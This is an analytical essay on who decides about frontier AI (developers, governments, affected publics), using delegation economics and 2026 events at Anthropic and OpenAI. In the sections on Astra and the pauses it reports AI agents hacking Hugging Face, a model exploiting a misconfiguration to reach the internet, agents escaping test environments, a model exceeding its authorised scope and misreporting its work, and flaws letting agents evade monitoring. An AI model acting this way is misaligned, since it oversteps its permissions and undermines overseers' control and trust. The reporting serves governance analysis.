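# Who Decides on Frontier AI: Developers, Governments and Affected Publics

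## What authority over frontier AI consists of

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at its time. The handful of companies that train such models, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, are called frontier developers. Laws that single out frontier models often define them by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. The same model can draft contracts, write software and look for weaknesses in computer networks, so a company's decisions about how to test it and when to release it affect many people who have never dealt with the company. Much of AI governance is an argument over who should make these decisions and who should answer for them.

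Three parties have a claim to authority over frontier AI. Developers have knowledge and control because their staff trained the model and they operate the computers it runs on. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, gives up most of that control. Governments have legal force. They can pass statutes, demand documents, impose fines and order a product off the market. The affected public consists of people and organisations harmed by an AI system that they neither built nor have legal power to regulate. Their claim rests on their losses and, in democracies, on their vote, which does not extend to other countries. The distinctions are not always clear. A ministry whose own network an AI system breaks into is both a victim and a regulator.

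### Five powers

Authority over a model includes at least five separate powers. The first is writing the rules, which means deciding which capabilities count as dangerous and what precautions follow. The second is seeing the evidence, including the test results, the model itself and the records of what it did in use. The third is stopping a system by halting its training, holding back its release or withdrawing it later. The fourth is checking whether the developer followed the rules. The fifth is obtaining redress, which people harmed by the system may be able to do, usually in the form of money but sometimes as a repair or an explanation.

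Different parties can hold these powers, as an invented case shows. A company called Calder has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in network software, and it wants to release the model in March. A law in Calder's home country requires every frontier developer to publish a safety framework, which states which capabilities the developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The law leaves the contents of the framework to the company, so Calder wrote most of the rule itself.

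Calder's engineers carry out the pre-deployment evaluation, which tests the model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. They see every result, including those of the tests they decided not to repeat. A government testing body gets two weeks of remote access to the model and no training records. The model scores just under Calder's own threshold. Calder's chief executive could still hold back the release for any reason, but a minister could do so only on a finding of serious danger, which she would have to defend in court with whatever her testers learned in two weeks. She allows the release. In the summer an external auditor, which Calder chose and pays, visits the company's offices to check whether it keeps its stated or legally required safeguards.

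In the autumn somebody uses the model to break into the booking system of a port in a country where Calder has no office, and the port closes for nine days. The port's operator had no part in the rule, saw no test results and could not have stopped the release. It may have a claim for redress, but to win, it must show that Calder's conduct caused the loss, largely from records that Calder keeps. Whether the law needs changing to help such claimants is disputed. The October 2026 Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* sides with Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who argues that product liability and tort law (the law of civil wrongs) already apply to AI companies. She may well be right that a claim exists, but the port operator would still have to prove it.

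The minister had the strongest formal power of anyone outside the company, but she had no good way to use it.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, the effective control over it. In the paper, an agent, such as a division manager, looks for projects and recommends one to a principal, such as a chief executive. The principal can always overrule the agent, and she will want to when she knows the options and prefers another. When she does not know them, overruling him means picking blindly, and some options are bad enough that a blind pick is worse than the agent's favourite. She therefore approves what he proposes, which gives him real authority without any formal authority.

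In Aghion and Tirole's notation, the principal learns the options with probability E and the agent with probability e. The principal therefore decides on its own judgment with probability E and approves the agent's proposal with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose a government has the formal right to decide on every release but learns enough to judge only one in ten, while the developer understands nine in ten. The government decides 10 per cent of cases itself and approves the developer's proposal in 81 per cent. In the remaining 9 per cent, neither knows enough to act. How much this matters to the government depends on congruence, the share α of its best possible payoff that the principal can expect from the agent's preferred project. If α is 0.7, the government gets 0.10 + 0.81 × 0.7, or about two thirds of what it would get if it were always well informed.

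An agent gains more real authority when its principal oversees too many activities to learn much about each. Urgency has the same effect, because a principal that waits for its own investigation forgoes the project's benefits in the meantime, and the shorter a product's life, the more cursory the check. A small public office that oversees several companies with frequent releases faces both conditions. In Aghion and Tirole's analysis, splitting authority among several principals, such as ministries or chambers of a legislature, can reduce the agent's real authority by adding a veto, or increase it by letting the agent play the principals off against one another.

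A right to refuse is still worth something to an uninformed principal. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that if one of the possible projects would leave her worse off than doing nothing, she can withhold approval until the agent rules it out with evidence she can verify. Requiring a developer to prove that a model is safe before release follows the same logic, and it also depends on verifiable evidence. A test score that nobody outside the company can reproduce is what the paper calls soft information, and amounts to a suggestion.

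Formal authority can also reduce the supply of information it depends on. When the two sides' aims are far apart, an agent who can be overruled gains by withholding information from the principal, whereas an agent with a secure right to decide has no such reason. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement between advance approval and full discretion, which they call contingent delegation. The agent goes ahead without asking, and the principal may stop him later, but only at a large loss. She will then step in only when the damage from leaving him alone exceeds the loss from intervening, and will let smaller harms pass. A power to withdraw a released AI model works this way once customers have built their businesses on the model.

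This theory is about organisations, chiefly firms. A state does not hire a frontier developer and cannot dismiss it, and the developer can turn to lobbyists, courts and sometimes other countries. These differences mostly strengthen the developer's position, so the distinction between the two kinds of authority still applies, but the paper's advice on when a principal should give up formal authority applies less well.

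### When handing over the decision pays

In AI governance, a public body delegates when it hands rule-writing, testing or checking to a private party. The public may be better off for this if the private party knows much more and wants nearly the same thing. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a principal does better to delegate to a better-informed agent than to ask for the agent's advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

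A standard example illustrates this numerically. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani 2000) works through it for financial advisers and traces it to papers by Holmström and by Crawford and Sobel. Suppose the right policy towards a new model is a number x, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 (the model is locked away) and 1 (it is open to everyone). The public's loss is the square of the distance between the policy chosen and x, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

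If the government knows only that x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, its best choice is the midpoint, 1/2. Its expected loss is then the variance of x, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. The developer knows x exactly but prefers a policy that is higher by an amount b, its bias. If the government delegates, the developer chooses x + b, and the public's loss is b² whatever the value of x. Delegation is therefore better for the public when b² is below 1/12, or b is below 1/(2√3), about 0.289. If b is 0.2, for example, the loss from delegation is 0.040, less than half the expected loss from choosing the midpoint.

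If the government asks the developer for x and then decides, the developer will overstate x because it expects the government to act on its answer, and the government will discount the answer because it expects the overstatement. The developer can therefore credibly give only coarse information. At b = 0.2, it can credibly report no more than whether x is below or above 0.1, and the government then picks the midpoint of the remaining range, 0.05 or 0.55. The expected loss is 0.061. Once b reaches 0.25, the developer can't credibly report anything about x, but until b reaches 0.289 the public still does better if the developer decides than if the government guesses.

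Delegation under a limit does better still. The government caps the policy at 1 − b, here 0.8, and lets the developer choose anything up to that limit. For values of x up to 0.6, the developer still gets the policy it prefers. For higher values the cap binds, which lowers the overall expected loss to b² − (4/3)b³, or 0.029. To set the cap correctly, the government has to know the developer's bias, as Ottaviani notes, though it need not know x. Dessein finds that a principal who keeps a veto over the agent's proposals is typically worse off than one who doesn't, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

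The government's remaining option is to learn about x for itself. Technical capacity is the staff, computing power, model access and methods that a government needs to judge a frontier model without relying on the developer's word. Britain and the United States have set up testing bodies to provide it. In the example, capacity reduces the variance of the government's estimate from 1/12 to a smaller number v. The government then expects to lose v if it decides and b² if it delegates, so it should decide for itself when v is below b². If a testing body reduces v to 0.02 and b is 0.2, the government expects to lose 0.02 by deciding and 0.04 by delegating.

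| Arrangement, with b = 0.2 | Expected loss to the public |
|---|---|
| Government decides without information | 0.083 |
| Government asks the developer, then decides | 0.061 |
| Developer decides freely | 0.040 |
| Developer decides under a cap of 0.8 | 0.029 |
| Government decides after its own testing, with v = 0.02 | 0.020 |

The testers in this example know much less than the developer, which knows x exactly. But their typical error, about 0.14 (the square root of 0.02), only has to be smaller than the distortion that the developer's interests would introduce, which is 0.2. A public body therefore does not need to match the expertise of a leading AI company for the government to be right to take the decision back. It does need to be more accurate when the developer is more trustworthy, and at b = 0.1, v would have to be below 0.01. If a well-chosen cap is available, v would have to be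 below 0.029 at b = 0.2, instead of 0.040.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example leaves out the cost of building capacity. If building the testing body costs the public k, in the same units as the losses, the condition becomes v + k < b². At b = 0.2 and v = 0.02, a body that cost more than 0.02 would not be worth having for this one decision, but it would serve for many decisions, which would lower the cost of each.

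The example also assumes that the government wants exactly what the public wants, but real governments have elections to win and industries to promote. If the government has a bias g, its expected loss rises to v + g², so with the same figures it should decide only while g is below about 0.14. The example also overstates the developer's knowledge. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of an international assessment of the science, says that evaluations before deployment do not always predict how a model behaves in the world. If the developer's estimate has a variance u, the expected loss from delegation rises to u + b², which weakens the case for delegating.

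The developer also partly chooses what it knows. Aghion and Tirole find that an agent whom nobody can overrule has more reason to become informed. But Deimen and Szalay (2019), in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, let the expert choose what to learn about, and find that an expert with the power to decide learns which action is best for himself. An expert who has to persuade somebody else may in some settings gather information that is equally useful to both, and asking for advice then beats delegation, the reverse of the ranking in the table. The second finding seems more relevant to concerns about AI, because a developer has strong commercial reasons to learn what its model can do for customers but much less reason to look for rare ways the model might harm third parties.

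The example has one "right" policy and one public loss, and neither takes account of the port operator abroad unless the government that decides chooses to count foreigners. If it does not, a testing body that brought v to zero would still lead to the wrong policy. Squared errors also treat a policy that is too lax as no worse than one that is too strict by the same amount, which is hard to accept where laxity could do irreversible damage.

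### Capture, and the starting position

A government's bias may come from the industry itself. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. This can happen without bribes, because a regulator that depends on companies for information, recruits and access to the product may come to see the problem as they do. In the example, a fully captured regulator has the developer's bias, g = b, and still knows less than the developer. With b = 0.2 and v = 0.02, the public's loss is 0.060, which is worse than openly letting the developer decide. Borrowing staff and access from developers improves a regulator's technical capacity, which lowers v, but it may also increase capture, which raises g.

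Companies can also try to choose their regulator. The Los Angeles Times column recalls that in 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of a cryptocurrency exchange, urged Congress to put digital assets under the underfunded Commodity Futures Trading Commission rather than the better-funded and more sceptical Securities and Exchange Commission. The column compares this to OpenAI's proposal to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American testing body, the main federal overseer of AI, and warns that the centre would become the industry's "cat's paw". Its evidence is that virtually every AI company belongs to a standards consortium run by the centre's parent agency. But academic research institutions belong to it too, and membership shows close ties, not that any decision has favoured the companies. The column makes a stronger case about the White House accord of September 2026, in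 which AI companies agreed to adopt internal controls and hire outside auditors, and which gave government no oversight role.

The companies start from a strong position. Industry produced over 90 per cent of notable frontier models in 2025, according to the *2026 AI Index Report*, an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Stanford HAI also reports that developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of the largest systems. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they make public, fell from 58 to 40, according to a Fudan University commentary on the survey.

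## Developers' own safety rules at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Both frameworks were voluntary at first, and both companies have since rewritten them. Each company also uses its framework to specify who on its staff may withhold a model.

### From threshold to decision

Under a safety framework, a developer names dangerous capabilities, tests each new model for them and requires certain safeguards if the model has them. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a High threshold, for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical threshold, for models that could open new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds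 of billions of dollars in damage.

A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity, in many well-defended real systems, without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's staff run automated tests first and turn to slower examinations by experts where they need more evidence. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. A model that crosses the High threshold needs safeguards before release. One that crosses the Critical threshold also needs them during development, since it could do damage from inside the company's own computers. The group only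 makes recommendations, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides and may accept any remaining risk. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

The people who decide whether a model meets the safety rules also decide whether to change them. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI may have had good reasons for the change, but it did not need anyone outside the company to accept them.

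*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, welcomes the framework's attention to models that act against their developer's intentions inside the company. But it objects that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally doesn't state how sure it must be that a safeguard works. OpenAI covers its legal duties, including those under the European Union's AI Act, in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The Preparedness Framework keeps its own definitions of catastrophic risk, which need not match the legal ones. The promises a regulator can most easily enforce may therefore differ from those OpenAI makes about the gravest dangers.

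Anthropic ties test results to consequences more loosely. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, still has capability thresholds. One concerns AI that would compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. For each threshold, Anthropic separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from those it recommends to the whole industry. It then publishes Risk Reports, which assess the danger from all its deployed models together.

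The chief executive and a designated officer are responsible for these judgments, and the board approves changes to the policy. They also answer to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect most of its directors. According to the log of amendments in Anthropic (2026), the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report since April 2026, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. The reviewer can criticise the report but can't block a model's release.

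### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's commitments were stronger until February 2026. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless measures were in place to keep the risk acceptable. If a model crossed a threshold before the required safeguards were ready, Anthropic was to find an interim measure that worked as well. If it couldn't find one, it was to withdraw the model or pause training.

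A footnote weakened the promise by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective on 24 February, Anthropic dropped the general pledge. An appendix on competitors contains a narrower one, under which Anthropic will delay development where necessary, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Alongside the Risk Reports, the company introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety goals. By April it had met two of them, neither of which could have delayed a model: launching a group of ambitious research projects and completing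 an internal report on how changes to its data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. In version 3.1 Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which is not a commitment outsiders can hold it to.

When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it argued that the old design had run into problems the company could not solve alone. The thresholds had proved hard to apply because tests in biology, for example, could neither show that the risk was low nor make a convincing case that it was high. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. The highest security levels required defences against the most capable states, which a company probably cannot build without government help. In the new policy, Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability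 to do safety research at the frontier.

A participant in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, replied that if Anthropic had meant its commitment to depend on other companies' conduct, it could have said so from the start. This critic read the old text as unconditional and called the change "of course massive". The footnote shows that the old pledge was never quite unconditional, but its exception applied only when a rival was at or near a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards. The new pledge lapses as soon as Anthropic no longer has a significant lead, which is normal in a close race, so the critic seems right about the size of the change.

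Anthropic's strategic argument may also be right, at least where rivals would carry on. But it is a reason to want someone who can bind all the companies at once, and it gives little support for letting each company decide for itself.

### Astra crosses OpenAI's top threshold

OpenAI first had to deal with its Critical threshold in August 2026, when it announced on the 7th that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

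OpenAI formally classified Astra on 1 September, and *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. Since those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the component that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. During this test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials it broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

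OpenAI then restricted access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, which would open first to a small group of testers and later to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their own systems. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters and monitoring had to catch the rest.

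OpenAI released the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, and published its *Safety overview* (2026) alongside it. In its framework, OpenAI had committed to halting further development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards for that level, but it had not specified them before Astra approached the threshold. It therefore worked out what a Critical model required in the same weeks that it was preparing one for release, and then judged that Astra met the standard.

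British government testers examined Astra before its release but had no power to block it. No outsider could have forced OpenAI to apply the Critical label, either. The Michael Dukakis Institute, an American think tank, writes that "'Critical' is OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI." Nobody outside the company can say how that threshold corresponds to another developer's scale. The institute also credits OpenAI with unusually good disclosure, including of facts against its own interest. That credit is fair, since a less candid developer could have kept testing until it found a reason to rate the model High instead.

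### Two pauses and a shelved release

In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After the breach, OpenAI paused training for the first time. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the pause on 18 August. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said that researchers could not proceed with their workloads until these met the new requirements, however long that took.

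OpenAI based this decision partly on a breach that had already happened and partly on the early results from Astra. It decided when to stop, what the new requirements were and when its systems had met them. In its account, OpenAI mentions no regulator that ordered the pause or had to approve ending it.

The second pause began on 20 September, after OpenAI's monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It did not tell the public that it had resumed until 23 October, three weeks later.

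The day before that announcement, two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) noted that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs. The reviewers had no say in whether OpenAI restarted training.

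In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model was not as good as the company wanted at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company rated the replacement Critical for cybersecurity and, unlike the smaller model launched with it, High for AI self-improvement. High in that category means roughly that the model helps each OpenAI researcher as much as having a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would.

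This decision is harder to classify than the pauses. A model that goes beyond its instructions is a danger, but it is also a poor product, so even a company with no interest in safety might have held it back. An outsider would need the internal test results to tell whether safety or product quality mattered more.

A court might in principle have ordered some of this. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped their testing environments, and asked the court to require safeguards. EconoTimes reported the suit about seven weeks after the September pause ended.

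### Knowledge, speed and the off switch

These episodes give some support to the case for developer authority. OpenAI's staff had Astra's test results within days and acted on them overnight, whereas a ministry would first have had to learn that the tests existed. OpenAI can also stop its models in a way that no government office could match from outside. By November it had a system called Control Room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of receiving the instruction, and that also stops the most capable research models if Control Room itself becomes unavailable.

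Speed matters most, however, when somebody has to stop a model. Restarting a training run or releasing a product can usually wait, and the delay costs the developer money without endangering anyone. A government could let developers stop at once but require its consent before they resume. Control of the off switch is also a limited argument for letting developers decide. They have to carry out a shutdown because they operate the computers, but someone else could order it.

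The argument from knowledge is the strongest of these, but the summer's events weakened it. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools. It later extended the monitoring, which took computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use to run. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, then found weaknesses. Because they still depended on the company for access, their findings support letting outsiders in but are only weak evidence that outsiders could replace the company's own testers.

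In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. A developer may therefore not know enough to apply its own rule, even though it knows more about its model than anyone else.

### Competition and the power to rewrite

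Both companies have provided for the possibility that a rival will be less careful. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that a clause added in April 2025 lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall risk does not increase. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risks had changed and would acknowledge the adjustment publicly. OpenAI would make that judgment itself, though it may not be able to inspect the competitor's safeguards.

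OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back development despite competition, but only briefly. OpenAI paused twice, first for two weeks, with some runs held back longer, and then for eleven days. It says the pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage, though it replaced the shelved model in under two months, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it says had nothing to do with any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. These delays don't show what a company would do if safety required it to wait a year while its rivals kept going. OpenAI complains that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

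Some of the industry's own employees recognized the limits of restraint by a single company in a July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Their view carries weight because they have the inside knowledge on which the case for developer authority depends. They also have an interest in a slowdown that binds every company, since it would harm their employer less than one it undertook alone.

Outsiders have trouble checking even how a company organises its self-assessment. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before each new stage of a model's development and says that the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety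 Advisory Group. Outsiders cannot tell from that wording which decisions the group sees.

Anthropic checks its own compliance with safety rules that it can also rewrite. In 2024 the company reviewed its compliance and found, among other lapses, that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It disclosed this and judged the risk minimal. It also extended the interval to six months, saying it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. In May 2025 it amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied that standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4.

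Anthropic amended its safety policy four times between February and July 2026. One change gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside review, and another redefined the threshold for helping to produce novel chemical and biological weapons. Both changes may have improved the policy. A developer learns from applying its rules, and a fixed text from 2023 would have served badly in 2026. OpenAI had the same reason to revise its framework when it announced a revision eleven days after its first warning about Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). But a company under commercial pressure can also give this reason for an amendment that merely suits it. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of its changes, so outsiders can compare the wording, but they have no vote on it.

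## The White House accord of September 2026

While Anthropic and OpenAI were rewriting their own policies, they and their rivals were telling the American government how to regulate them. Several of their proposals would have given a public body a role in testing new models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, leaves both the testing and the checking to the companies.

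### What the developers had asked for

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in early June 2026, proposed a federal law. Developers of the most capable models would have to submit them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend precautions but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer would publish CAISI's findings with its response and hire an outside auditor each year to check its compliance. The law would also preempt, or displace, state laws on the same risks.

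Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), in a commentary also called *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviews the blueprint clause by clause. She concludes that an evaluator who can't withhold permission isn't really a gate, and that the deadline would weaken the rule most when CAISI was busiest. She would rather give CAISI a limited extension when it is late. A draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year. At that level, she expects CAISI to run short of experts, whom industry pays better, before it runs short of computing power. She also points out that CAISI would develop its tests with the companies and rely on their measurements. The companies would therefore have much of the real authority over the standard, even though a public body would have formal authority.

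Eight days later, Anthropic asked for stronger government powers. Under the framework in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the government could block or deter the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeat violations. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, at companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that unsafe releases should be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

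By mid-July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had published memos of their own. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three men wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a single US-led body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. They disagreed about how much power the government should have over a release. OpenAI's position is unclear because its June blueprint ruled out a power to block releases and its later policy agenda does not address the question, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026).

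According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Google proposes a Federal AI Regulation Organization to which developers would themselves certify any significantly more capable model before releasing it. Meta rejects pre-release review. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that even a month's delay could make the United States lose its lead, and offers instead to give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. If Meta kept to it, this offer could give officials an earlier look than the other plans do, but no way to act on what they saw.

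On 12 September Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he shifted his emphasis and called for companies to start without waiting for a law. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out the plan. Each frontier developer would first give a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check how it trains and safeguards its models and to report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones. Altman promised to match the first step, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan.

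| Plan | Who would write the rules | Who would enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | Congress, building on state laws; CAISI would develop the tests with developers | Auditors hired by the developer, and the courts; nobody outside could block a release |
| Anthropic, June | Congress; each developer would still write its own safety framework | Government, with power to block a release and impose fines |
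| Google | A body funded by industry and supervised by government | The same body, relying on developers' own certificates and annual audits |
| Amodei, September | Companies acting together, in parallel with legislation | The companies, with embedded evaluators checking them |

An agreement among developers to limit the pace of AI progress could be illegal, so Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver, Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat such a deal as competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation, which the Sherman Act forbids, and that the existing protection for joint research covers it only in part. An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could copy the exemption that lets companies share information about cybersecurity threats. That exemption seems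 a good model for exchanging test results, but it is a poor one for limits on progress. Firms that warn each other of a software flaw still compete, whereas firms that agree to slow down stop competing on what their customers pay for.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that the plan would protect established companies from newcomers. It also quotes Amodei as saying that regulating all American frontier companies would be the most effective way to slow down, since it would cover unwilling companies too. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most start-ups, at least until they grew. The objection is stronger against the voluntary version, in which the companies would choose the limit and outsiders could hardly tell whether it was set for safety or to protect profits.

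### The four layers of the accord

The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The accord makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments, which are called "layers" in the text.

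The bottom layer is a set of internal controls. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developer intends) during training and in use, especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It is also to ensure that the models don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. The company's own staff design and run the controls and report to a committee of its board. If a control fails, the company is to find and fix the problem.

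An internal team above this checks whether the controls work and whether anyone has fixed the problems. The company appoints the team, which also reports to the board committee. Its members may therefore have to criticise colleagues who have more influence over their careers than the committee does. The accord promises to "empower" them but gives them no stated right to halt a training run.

An external auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company picks this auditor too. Kumari observes in *US AI accord* that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The assessment is also narrow, because weak controls can operate as intended. The findings go to the board committee, and the four commitments include no duty to publish them or send them to the government. State legislators have started to address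 the difficulty of keeping an auditor independent of the client that pays it.

The board committee is the top layer. The company chooses its members from its own directors, and the committee is responsible for making sure that managers address what the teams and auditors find. The commitment describes the committee as independent but does not specify of whom. At Anthropic, its members could be directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would give "independent" some meaning. If the committee ignores a finding, nobody above it has a duty to act. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The Standard, carrying a Reuters report, notes that it has no stated consequences for a company that does not comply.

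How much the accord changes depends on the company. OpenAI already had controls, an advisory group and a board committee. For Meta, whose policy statement did not mention external audits, the third layer is a real concession. But no signatory gave up control over its releases or had to accept the embedded evaluators whom Amodei and Altman had promised seventeen days earlier. In terms of the delegation example, the government let the developers decide without setting a cap or arranging to learn anything.

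The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. A president's signature on a voluntary agreement does not exempt them from the Sherman Act, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. It also notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" development.

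### The Super Intelligence Force and the December dates

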